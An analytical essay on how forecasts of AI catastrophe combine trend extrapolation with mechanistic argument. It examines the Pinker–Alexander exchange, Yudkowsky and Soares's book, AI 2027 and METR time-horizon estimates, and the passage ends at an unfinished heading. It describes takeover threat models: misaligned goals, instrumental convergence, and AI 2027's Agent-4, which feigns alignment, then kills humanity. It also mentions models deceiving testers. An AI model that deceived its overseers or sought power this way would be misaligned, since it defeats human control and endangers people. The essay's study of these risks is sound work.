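# Trend extrapolation and mechanistic argument in forecasts of AI catastrophe

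## Two kinds of argument for AI catastrophe

AI catastrophe means that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. It has never happened, so nobody can estimate its probability by counting past cases. Forecasters have to argue from what they can observe or reason about today. They use trend extrapolation and mechanistic argument, which readers often confuse.

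Trend extrapolation means forecasting a quantity by continuing the pattern of its past values. A mechanistic argument predicts an outcome from the causes that would produce it, whether or not anyone has seen that outcome before. Critics often charge that predictions of AI catastrophe only extrapolate current trends. The psychologist Steven Pinker made a version of this charge in 2026, which Alexander (2026) quotes and answers in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Many forecasters reply that they reason about what a capable system with goals would do, whatever the trends show.

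That dispute is about whether forecasts of AI catastrophe rest on trend extrapolation, and whether extrapolation would be a sound basis for them if they did. A critic could be right about one question and wrong about the other.

### A town and a bridge

Planners forecasting a town's population usually start with past censuses. Suppose a town had 10,000 people in 1970 and 12,000 in 1980. A planner can extend this trend without knowing why people moved there. A straight line adds 2,000 people a decade, which gives 14,000 for 1990 and 16,000 for 2000. A constant growth rate of 20 per cent a decade gives 14,400 and 17,280.

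Simple trend extrapolation can work surprisingly well. In *Factors Affecting the Accuracy of Subcounty Population Forecasts*, Rayer and Smith (2010) tested six simple methods on 383 Florida cities, towns and villages and on the unincorporated parts of 66 counties. Extending a straight line gave the most precise forecasts on average, over both ten and twenty years, and assuming a constant growth rate gave the worst. They also cite many earlier studies in which simple extrapolation did at least as well as more complex models. But errors grew with the length of the forecast, and the trend methods gave forecasts that were too high for places that had been growing fast and too low for places that had been shrinking.

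Trend extrapolation can predict a change in direction. In Maine, the city of Portland's share of its county's population was falling, and the county's growth was slowing every year. The state combined these two trends to project that Portland's population would start to shrink. It added the usual warning that past trends "may or may not hold into the future".

An engineer who has to say whether a bridge will fail under a load it has never carried can calculate the load at which some part gives way from the shape of the structure, the strength of its materials and the way forces spread through it. Extrapolating from the bridge's record would only predict that it will survive, because it has stood under every load so far. Bagge, Popescu and Elfgren's *Failure tests on concrete bridges* reviews 40 tests in which 28 bridges were loaded until they failed. The Elk River Bridge in the United States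 failed at 7,280 kilonewtons, and theory had put its capacity at about 93 per cent of that. Across the review, the calculations tended to err on the safe side by underestimating capacity, but in almost a third of the tests the bridge failed in a way the engineers had not expected, mostly by shearing where they had expected bending.

Bagge and colleagues also explain why a record of everyday loads is weak evidence about extreme ones. Structures respond nonlinearly, so their behaviour in normal service may not represent their behaviour near failure. The calculations have a weakness too, since engineers often derive the strength formulas from small laboratory specimens. Reasoning from causes still needs evidence about the parts and how they interact, but this may be available when evidence about the whole is not. In *Full Scale Destructive Bridge Test Allows Prediction of Ultimate Capacity*,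 engineers loaded a steel bridge with the equivalent of 17 heavy design trucks, and it mostly just flexed. They then used a validated computer model to estimate its limit at 41 trucks.

### Mechanisms with and without an agent

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes the first human-made self-sustaining nuclear reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is among the best-known writers on catastrophic risk from AI. The reaction depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons to which each neutron led. A reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if *k* is above 1. Fermi had calculated from the physics that *k* would rise above 1 between the pile's 56th and 57th layers of uranium bricks, so the team put in neutron-absorbing rods before completing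 layer 57.

They then drew one rod out in six-inch steps. After each step the neutron count rose and levelled off. Someone who had only the readings would have expected it to level off again. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said the count would now keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later. *k* was 1.0006, and the growth was slow only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerge after a delay. If *k* had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second.

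Yudkowsky does not offer Fermi's nuclear pile as an analogy for AI, and he concedes that nobody understands intelligence as well as Fermi understood neutrons. The case supports only the modest point that someone who understands the causes of a trend can sometimes predict a break that could not be predicted from the trend alone. It gives no reason to think that anyone understands AI that well.

He also notes that a goal-directed system might resist attempts to control it, whereas a heap of uranium bricks does not push out an absorbing rod. A goal-directed system chooses actions for their expected effect on some outcome and adjusts when obstacles arise. Optimisation is a broader idea that means searching among possible actions or designs for those that score highest by some standard. A chess program optimises when it looks for the move most likely to win. Yudkowsky also counts natural selection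 as an optimiser, though it does not plan.

Misalignment is a difference between the goals an AI system pursues and those its makers intended. The best-known mechanistic argument for AI catastrophe is that a highly capable, goal-directed system with misaligned goals would come into conflict with people even if it were not hostile to them, because agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation (a thesis called instrumental convergence). This argument does not rely on a growth curve. It also gives no date and leaves open whether anyone will build such a system, so many forecasters use trends to address those questions.

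### Outside views and inside views

Research on human judgement also distinguishes between outside and inside views. Forecasters take an outside view when they estimate from how similar cases turned out, without modelling the details of the case at hand, and an inside view when they estimate from the details and causes of the case itself. The past cases a forecaster chooses as similar enough for an outside view are called the reference class. In Yudkowsky's example, people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year than if they picture this year's shopping in detail. The more detail they picture, the more optimistic and less accurate they become. Mechanistic arguments are inside views. Extrapolation is closer to the outside view, but it uses the quantity's own past in place of similar cases.

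Advanced AI has no obvious reference class, whereas this year's shopping can be compared with last year's. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Yudkowsky quotes at length, chose the great accelerations in growth that came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and inferred that after the next one the economy would double every week to month. A participant in an online discussion chose "beliefs in coming of a new world", a class with no successes, and concluded that nothing much would happen. Yudkowsky takes such disagreement as a sign that AI is too different from the past cases for the method to work well. Hanson worries that people invent new mechanisms far too easily, and thinks a mechanism should be shown to work on familiar cases before anyone relies on it for remote ones. Both points seem right, but neither settles how much weight to give a mechanism when no close precedent exists.

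Trends have been used both to reassure people about AI and to warn them. Palladium's magazine essay *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) observes that people have repeatedly expected technology to destroy civilisation and that civilisation is still here. It suggests that a common social pattern may lie behind these predictions, but grants that the reasoning for each should be judged separately. A long run of false alarms is some reason to distrust the next one, but it cannot show where the next one goes wrong. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a warning based on a trend, the mathematician and novelist Vinge extrapolated the steady improvement of computer hardware to predict superhuman intelligence, and named human extinction as one possible result.

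### Three schools of thought about the singularity

Vinge used "singularity" to mean the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes existing models of the future useless. Other writers used the word to mean other things. Yudkowsky was annoyed that these meanings were being mixed, so he separated three schools of thought in an essay for the blog of his institute, MIRI (2007). He gave each school a core claim and a strong claim.

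The core claim of **accelerating change** is that people expect about as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes but should expect more, because technological progress builds on itself and speeds up. The strong claim is that it does so along smooth curves, typically exponential, so that a forecaster can say with fair precision when AI will arrive. Yudkowsky's main example of an advocate was the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy, using 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. By his figures, it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Kurzweil is as close to a pure extrapolator as anyone in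 this literature, but he also explains the trend by arguing that each generation of tools helps to build the next and that cheaper computing attracts more investment. He expected the outcome to be good, with machine intelligence continuing human civilisation. Vinge had looked at much the same hardware trend and feared extinction, so the trend alone cannot explain either man's view of the outcome.

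The core claim of the **event horizon** school is that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from anything people have known. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict such a future at all, because knowing what a smarter mind would do requires being that smart. Yudkowsky attributed this school to Vinge, though Vinge's own paper contains many guesses about that future.

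The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called it "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. His argument does not refer to a past rate of progress. The process is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI. Yudkowsky's core claim is that this feedback loop exists. His strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, so that capability surges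 as the number of neutrons did in Fermi's nuclear pile.

The strong claim is much harder to establish, because a loop can exist and still be weak. If most of the easy discoveries are gone, each gain in ability might lead to a smaller one, and the process would fizzle out. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes a software loop, which has the shortest delays, from loops through chip technology and chip production, which require building factories. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates the direction of such predictions from their speed and scale. A reader can accept that AI will increasingly build AI and still doubt that this will transform the world within a few years. An intelligence explosion also does not have to end badly. Irving John Good thought that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early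 (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good's*).

Yudkowsky held that the three core claims support one another. If advances in technology speed up further advances, then technology that improves intelligence should do so most of all, and minds smarter than humans would make the results stranger than faster gadgets could.

The strong claims contradict each other. A forecaster who extends Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to the year 2099, well past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, claims to know something about a world that the event-horizon school calls unpredictable. The forecaster also assumes that superhuman engineers would improve chips no faster than human ones did. Yudkowsky once raised this second objection with Kurzweil in person, and Kurzweil answered that superintelligence was what would keep Moore's Law going. Yudkowsky responds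 in the 2013 paper with a deliberately naive calculation. If human engineers double computer speeds every 18 months, and the engineers then themselves run on computers, the next doubling takes 9 months, the one after that 4.5, and the series reaches infinite speed after 36 months. He used this calculation, whose result he did not believe, to argue that a trend produced by human engineers may not continue once the engineers are no longer human. Economists would recognise this objection as the Lucas critique.

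Total unpredictability is also hard to square with a confident forecast of an explosion. Yudkowsky later answered that one can sometimes predict where an optimiser will end up without predicting its steps. A passenger whose friend is driving to the airport in a strange city knows the destination but not the turns. Deep Blue's programmers could expect their chess computer to win without knowing its moves. This answer works when the forecaster knows the goal, but a misaligned system's goal is in doubt. Forecasters of catastrophe therefore need a further argument about which intermediate goals such a system would pursue.

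LessWrong, the discussion site where much of this debate took place, mainly uses "singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion, but individual forecasters have seldom kept to one kind of argument. Vinge based his date on the trend in computer hardware, writing that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He used mechanistic arguments to predict the consequences, for instance that people could not confine a mind that thought a million times faster than they did. Good, whose argument was mechanistic, also gave a date, judging it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against his timing but has no bearing on what such a machine would do once built.

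## Finding out what a forecast rests on

Vinge based his predicted date on a trend and his fears on a mechanistic argument, and most forecasters since have also combined the two. A reader therefore learns more by asking what supports each part of a single forecast than by asking whether the forecaster is an extrapolator.

### Labelling the premises and removing them

The first step is to write out the full conclusion, including the outcome and any date or probability the forecaster gives, because each may rest on different premises. The second is to list every premise the conclusion needs, including unstated ones. Critics sometimes do this more carefully than advocates. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a sceptical talk about the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book of the same name, starts by listing the premises Bostrom's argument needs, beginning with the observation that thinking minds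 exist.

The next step is to label each premise by the kind of support it has. A trend premise is based on the past movement of a measured quantity, a mechanism on an account of causes, and an analogy on something similar that happened in another case. If the forecaster simply finds the premise likely, it is a bare judgement. Experts can judge well without being able to explain how, but outsiders cannot check such judgements.

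The last step is to cross out all the premises with one label, see what still follows from the rest, then restore them and repeat with the next label. Crossing out a premise means treating it as unknown, not as false. The table shows this for an invented forecast of a 30 per cent chance that an AI system will take control of the world by 2032.

| Premise | Label | What remains without it |
|---|---|---|
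| AI will do a year of skilled work unaided by 2032, because the tasks it can complete keep getting longer | Trend | The same danger, with no date |
| Training leaves such systems with goals nobody intended, which are easier to reach with people out of the way | Mechanism | Very capable AI by 2032, and no reason to expect harm |
| People would lose the contest, as other apes lost to humans | Analogy | A conflict with an unknown winner |
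| Companies will deploy the systems despite warnings | Bare judgement | A danger only if someone takes the risk, and no basis for the 30 per cent |

Whether a premise counts as trend or mechanistic depends on the reason given for it. "AI will become more capable than people" is a trend premise if the forecaster points to successive models, and a mechanistic one if the forecaster argues that nothing in physics makes the human brain the limit. If a forecaster gives both reasons, removing the trend changes little, because the other reason still supports the premise. The reader has to remove both to see how much of the forecast depended on the premise.

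Mechanistic arguments need closer inspection than trends, since anyone can present a hunch as a cause. If a forecaster says that an AI system would seek power because power is useful, a reader can ask which goals it is useful for, over what period and against what resistance. Where the forecaster has no answer, the premise is a bare judgement and should be relabelled as one. Arepo (2026) makes roughly this complaint in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, arguing that the concept is too unclear for how heavily predictions of AI takeover implicitly rely on it.

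### Why a capability curve cannot reach catastrophe

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, plots the time horizon of successive models. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. A forecaster can extend this curve from hours to months to centuries, but it will still show only the length of tasks, not extinction or loss of control. To get from "AI can do a century of work" to "people lose control", the forecaster has to add a premise about what the system would do, or what people would do with it, such as making a pathogen.

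Extrapolating a more alarming measure helps only a little. Someone could plot how often AI models deceive their testers and extend the trend, but that would produce a forecast of more deception. Estimating the risk of a total failure from the rate of small ones would still require a premise about how the small failures lead to the total one, and there are no past cases to check that premise against.

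Alexander's published numbers show that a trend used to forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive is not enough to forecast whether humanity will survive it. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI that could do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. Partly on the basis of METR's graph, he gives it a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, reports that Alexander's odds of AI wiping out humanity have ranged from one in five to one in three. If AI can cause extinction only after AGI arrives, and the chance of AGI ever arriving is at least 0.75, then the chance of extinction given AGI is at most 0.33 divided by 0.75, or about 44 per cent. On his figures, people are more likely than not to survive AGI.

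### The exchange between Pinker and Alexander

On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, challenged Pinker to a public debate about AI. Six days later Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calling such debates a spectator sport. He stood by his view that most doom scenarios are preposterous and listed four arguments, which Alexander answered on 6 October.

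The first is the charge of extrapolation. In a passage Alexander reproduces, Pinker wrote that the scenarios treat intelligence as "a quantity of power which may be extrapolated from animals" through dull and smart humans to AI and finally to an omniscient superintelligence. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can know only what observation and experiment reveal.

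The technology writer Kevin Kelly made the same charge before this exchange. On his blog, The Technium, he criticised Bostrom for graphing intelligence as a single rising line, like loudness in decibels, from a small animal up to a genius. Once someone has drawn the line, it is easy to imagine it continuing. The criticism applies more to the graph than to Bostrom's views, though, since *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes him observing that many machines and animals already outperform people in narrow domains.

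Alexander openly extrapolates. He writes that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point AI will pass human level. He says his argument needs nothing more complicated. He accepts that progress will flatten eventually, but argues in a separate essay on S-shaped curves that there is no good reason to expect it to flatten just short of human level.

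Alexander also reviews Pinker's forecasts. In 2022 language models could not reliably say how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to the two already there. Alexander expected larger models to get past such failures, and Pinker guessed they would not. In 2023 Pinker noted that chatbots could not work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially. GPT-4 could add the trophies, and an OpenAI model slightly beyond GPT-6 has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, among the most famous in mathematics. Alexander picked these examples to embarrass an opponent, but Pinker did make these forecasts and got them wrong. Alexander's extrapolation was the better guide to whether AI would keep improving.

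Alexander's defence of intelligence as a single quantity is less convincing. He cites studies in which mental abilities are correlated in humans, other primates and rats, and says the same holds for AI, because the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and forecast politics best. But comparing successive generations of AI cannot show a common factor, since any skills that improved over the same years would look correlated. His extrapolation doesn't need a common factor, only that the skills keep improving together. Pinker's point about experiments also still holds. A system that reasons superbly may still have to wait months for a result, which could slow it down a great deal without making it safe.

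Pinker also has a separate objection about mechanism, which concerns what an AI system would want. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018) he argued that being smart is different from wanting something, and he later mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". Readers discussing *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* quoted that line and complained that he showed no familiarity with instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI system might want control only as a means to some dull end. Forecasters of catastrophe also separate intelligence from goals, because it follows that a very intelligent system need not have decent goals. They disagree with Pinker about whether such a system would treat people as obstacles.

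By late November the dispute had moved towards that question. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) summarises the two men's essays in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand. In this account, Alexander believes that AI can have goals its builders never intended and that people will hand power over to it. Pinker answers that AI relies on chips and electricity that people produce, and he treats this reliance as a safeguard. He dismisses Alexander's odds of 25 to 30 per cent as "moods with decimal points". The piece is satire, so its summary is rough, but both points it attributes to Alexander are about behaviour, and neither is extrapolated from a trend.

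Alexander expects superhuman AI soon because of the trend, and without it his warning is conditional on someone building such an AI. His premises about unintended goals and handing over power explain how a GPT-9 smarter than people would hurt them. Pinker's charge is therefore right about the argument that superhuman AI is coming soon, where Alexander admits and defends relying on a trend, but wrong about the argument that it would be dangerous. Pinker's quip about moods is a fair description of the 25 or 30 per cent estimate, which is Alexander's own judgement and doesn't follow from the trend or the mechanism.

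The same test applies to Pinker's reassurance. His doubts about further improvement seem to have been mostly unsupported judgement. His argument about chips and electricity is mechanistic, and it addresses the half of Alexander's case that the charge of extrapolation doesn't cover. It holds only while people still run the chip factories and power stations.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

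In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. Their thesis gives no date, and they think the outcome is much easier to predict than the timing.

The premises are easier to see in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a separate introduction from MIRI that Yudkowsky and Soares co-wrote. It claims that AI capability has no ceiling at the human level, that a superintelligence would very likely behave in a goal-oriented way, that it would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous.

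Only the first of these could rest on a trend, and even there Bensinger and colleagues rely mostly on what happened when computers took over other tasks. Within a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. By the labels above, this is an analogy. It supports the claim that AI can pass quickly through the range of human ability, but Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, unlike running a company or a laboratory.

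The book's argument depends most on its third premise. Yudkowsky and Soares reason that engineers do not write an AI system's goals. Instead, engineers adjust billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well in training, and many different sets of goals could produce the same high scores. The book supports this with the example of natural selection, which favoured ancestors who passed on their genes and yet produced people who use contraception and put calorie-free sweetener in their coffee. The adjustment of numbers is a mechanism, but the book relies heavily on the analogy with evolution to persuade readers that an AI's goals would differ greatly from what it was trained for.

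The charge of mere extrapolation does not apply to this book, because its conclusion would stand without any of the trends. It would read the same if nobody could build a superintelligence before 2060, though it would lose its urgency. Bensinger and colleagues would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades off, but these dates do not support any of the four premises. The argument does depend on the mechanisms, and nothing would be left of it without them. Removing only the analogies would leave the argument in place, but the confidence in the title would look much too high, because nobody has observed the goals of a superintelligence.

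Critics have made nearly the opposite charge, that too little in the book depends on observation. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay by Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, points out that millions of people use AI every day in situations its training never covered. It argues that the book's theory would most naturally predict that these people would catch AI plotting to kill everyone, but they rarely if ever do. The essay quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's reply that language models are "noisy sources of evidence", because a general reasoner's behaviour reveals little about its motives. Mechanize thinks this reply makes the theory impossible to refute.

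A misaligned system too weak to win a conflict would have reason to behave well, so good behaviour today cannot rule out misalignment. But if catching an AI system in a plot would raise someone's estimate of the danger, then looking hard and finding no plot must lower it, at least a little.

Mechanize also objects that the book never lays out its premises cleanly. In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a commenter who signs as S.K. replies that the arguments fit into a few phrases, and begins summarising them chapter by chapter. The reply seems right, since *The Problem* states them in four sentences, but defending the premises is harder than listing them. In The Argument's review of the book, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the reviewer accepts that a superintelligence could probably kill everyone and finds the book strongest on that point, but wishes it had done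 far more to spell out and defend its implicit assumptions.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that AI systems with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. If he is right, a reader could accept that training produces strange goals and still reject the conclusion that everyone dies. The book partly answers this by arguing that engineers can test a system only while it is too weak to take over, but their methods then have to work the first time on a system that is strong enough, so nobody could have tested the inputs that matter most. Carlsmith and the book disagree about how well training carries over to new situations, and extending a capability curve would not settle that.

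### AI 2027

Trends matter much more in *AI 2027*, which Alexander co-wrote and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. It tells the story, at first almost month by month, of a fictional company called OpenBrain whose AI systems take over more and more of its AI research. Research supplements explain where the dates come from. One extends METR's time-horizon trend to estimate when an AI system could do the work of the best human programmers. Another estimates how much faster research would go once AI did most of it. This second estimate relies on a mechanism, recursive self-improvement, and on the authors' guesses about how strong its effect would be, rather than on the measured trend.

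In the story, training rewards an AI system called Agent-4 for succeeding at its tasks and for appearing honest, and it ends up with goals of its own. Researchers find signs of this, and the scenario's two endings depend on whether a committee decides to keep using the system. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, which designs a successor loyal to Agent-4. In the passages Pinker quotes, the eventual superintelligence waits until "it looks like alignment was solved", gives people cures for most diseases and ends poverty. Then, in mid-2030, it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee stops using Agent-4, the company returns to designs whose reasoning people can read, and humanity survives, with a few people holding enormous power.

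The two endings of AI 2027 share every data point up to the committee's decision, so the trends cannot explain why they differ. Removing the trends would take away the 2027 date and most of the pace. If the premises about Agent-4's goals were removed instead, the dates would remain, but the race ending would stop at the cures and prosperity and not go on to catastrophe.

Pinker, writing about six weeks before 2027, points out that it was the authors' most likely year when they published, and that their medians were "somewhat longer". But that was their most likely year for the arrival of AGI, and the extermination he quotes comes about three years later. If 2027 passes without AGI, that will be evidence against the trend and the guesses about faster research, but little evidence about what a misaligned superintelligence would do. The AI Futures Project has since revised its dates.

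The most detailed published attack on the dates came in June 2025 from a pseudonymous critic, titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One target was a version of the time-horizon curve in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *d* months, the total time for all the doublings, including the first, has a limit:

*d* + 0.9*d* + 0.81*d* + … = *d* / (1 − 0.9) = 10*d*

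With a first doubling of six months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 60 months, wherever it starts. Titotal objected that the forecast depended mostly on the choice of curve, and that even an absurdly short starting horizon would hardly delay the result. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, conceded some errors and changed the model but defended an accelerating curve. One argument for it is that an AI system able to do everything people can do would have no limit on the length of the tasks it could complete, so its time horizon has to become infinite at some point.

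That argument may be right, but it rests on a claim about what long tasks require, not on the measured points. The charge of extrapolation therefore fits the dates in *AI 2027* better than anything else in these four cases. Even there it is incomplete, because *AI 2027* departs from the measured trend for mechanistic reasons. Titotal's objection works better as a complaint about an unsupported mechanism than about extrapolation.

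The obvious criticism of the ending of AI 2027 is Pinker's point that AI depends on human industry. The scenario addresses this by having the superintelligence cover prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels before it attacks anyone. A reader who accepts that this would end the dependence can still doubt that it could happen by 2030, and the speed of that construction is mostly a matter of judgement.

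### Gradual disempowerment

All three forecasts so far depend on an AI system that pursues its own goals against people. Jan Kulveit and colleagues drop that premise in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025). They argue that people could permanently lose control of the future even if no AI system ever seeks power and each one does roughly what its operator asks.

Their mechanism starts from the reasons economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. Voting and consumer choice are two of them. Another is that these institutions cannot run without people. Companies need workers, and the wages they pay let workers decide what gets made. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so they have to keep many citizens content. Culture spreads through human minds, so it cannot stray too far from what people will accept.

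Suppose AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute for people in one role after another. A company that refuses to replace its staff falls behind rivals that do, so each replacement makes sense to the company making it. As human labour loses its value, people lose the leverage that came with being needed. The losses also spread from one institution to another. Firms that earn their money through AI can spend it on lobbying, and a government that collects its revenue from those firms has less reason to listen to voters who object. By the time most people want to reverse the process, they may no longer be able to.

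The argument still depends on some trend bringing AI to the point where it can replace people in nearly every role, but it does not depend on a particular date or on superintelligence. Without the trend, a conditional warning remains, as it did with Yudkowsky and Soares. Analogies add minor support. For example, governments that live off oil revenue can neglect their taxpayers, and many do, though Norway does not. The conclusion fails only if the mechanism is removed, so this argument is not mere extrapolation either.

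Pinker's mockery of a machine's lust for domination does not apply to this argument, in which no machine wants to dominate. His insurance argument is more relevant because it assumes that dependence on people will continue, and Kulveit and colleagues describe how ordinary competition could end that dependence.

The weak point in Kulveit and colleagues' argument is its judgement about how people would respond. If AI systems do what their users ask, citizens could ask them for early warning and for help organising a response, and citizens would still have the vote during much of the process. The argument requires competition to outpace that response in every major country, permanently. Countries have sometimes restrained competition that was hurting all of them, as when they phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and sometimes failed to, as with overfishing.

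## Extrapolating a measure of AI capability

To predict a date by extrapolation, a forecaster needs a measure of AI capability. The usual choice is METR's time horizon, which *AI 2027* relied on for part of its timing. The *New York Times* has compared the time horizon's growth to Moore's Law. But a time horizon is a statistical estimate, unlike the number of transistors on a chip, which engineers can count, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) stress in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Its value depends on choices that METR and the forecaster make.

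### From timed tasks to a doubling time

METR starts with tasks that a computer can score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, used 170 of them, and a revision in January 2026 raised the number to 228. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and they range from looking up a fact to programming work that takes about 30 hours.

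METR then pays skilled people to attempt the tasks and times them, typically collecting about four attempts per task. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task is rated at two hours. For 29 per cent of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead.

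Next, METR runs each AI model about six times on every task and fits a curve to the successes and failures. If *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the time a person needs, in minutes, the curve is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

Here *α* reflects how able the model is, and *β* reflects how quickly its success falls off as tasks get longer. The left side is zero when *p* is one half, so the 50 per cent time horizon is the *t* at which log₂ *t* = *α* / *β*. For example, a hypothetical model with *α* = 4.14 and *β* = 0.6 has a horizon of about 120 minutes. It would have an 80 per cent chance of completing a 24-minute task and a 14 per cent chance of completing a 16-hour one.

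The two hours in a two-hour horizon is the time the tasks take people, and models usually finish much faster. A model with that horizon does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

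The last step is to plot the logarithm of each model's horizon *h* against its release date *D* and fit a straight line:

log₂ *h* = *a* + *D* / *T*

*T* is the doubling time. METR does not use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the steady growth is a finding rather than an assumption. METR chose an exponential because it fitted the data for models released from 2019 to 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve did, and because no one can tell from data that predate any slowdown where an S-shaped curve would flatten.

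### From a doubling time to a date

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 revision, puts the doubling time at 196.5 days over the whole series. That figure combines new estimates with old ones for the models before 2023, and METR gives no interval for it. The estimate from the old tasks alone was 195.8 days, with an interval of 162 to 223. For models released since 2023, the revised doubling time is 130.8 days, with an interval of 107 to 161. For models released since 2024, it is 88.6 days, again without an interval.

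Suppose a forecaster wants to predict when a model will reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. The forecaster starts from the horizon of about 12 hours that METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in early February 2026. Getting from 12 to 167 hours takes log₂(167 / 12) = 3.8 doublings. If each doubling takes 196.5 days, the horizon reaches 167 hours after 747 days, in February 2028. If each takes 130.8 days, it does so after 497 days, in June 2027. The two dates are eight months apart only because of the choice of window.

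The starting point is uncertain too. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reports an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The table shows how many days it would take to reach 167 hours from the middle and from each end of that interval.

| Window | Doubling time (days) | From 5.3 hours | From 12 hours | From 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole series | 196.5 | 978 | 747 | 263 |
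| Since 2023 | 130.8 | 651 | 497 | 175 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 | 441 | 337 | 119 |

METR's later figures do little to narrow this range. In May 2026 it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the plot, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks. A forecaster can therefore safely start from a horizon of at most 16 hours, which is 3.4 doublings short of a working month. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the pace of the original plot as one doubling every four months. At that pace, counting from May 2026, the horizon would reach a working month in about June 2027. With a doubling every 196.5 days, it would do so in March 2028. If the best model was already well past 16 hours in May 2026, both dates are too late.

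Forecasters have to choose which period to fit the trend to, and no statistical rule settles the choice. A longer period includes more models but averages over years in which developers trained them in different ways, while a shorter one follows recent changes but can be skewed by a single unusual model. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and about 210 historically. The 2025 figure covered less than eight months of releases.

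Cotra's forecast shows how a trend fitted over a long window can mislead. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours in case growth had sped up. Within weeks METR had its 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, and she concluded that she had been much too conservative. The true horizon might have been 5.3 hours, so the estimate alone could not prove her conclusion, but it favoured the faster trend.

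A forecaster who picks the window after seeing the dates can choose almost any answer in the table. Showing the date from each plausible window is fairer, as is giving a causal reason for choosing one, for example that a new training method arrived in 2024 and will keep working. That reason would be a mechanistic premise inside a trend forecast and would need its own evidence.

### Choosing the success rate and the measure

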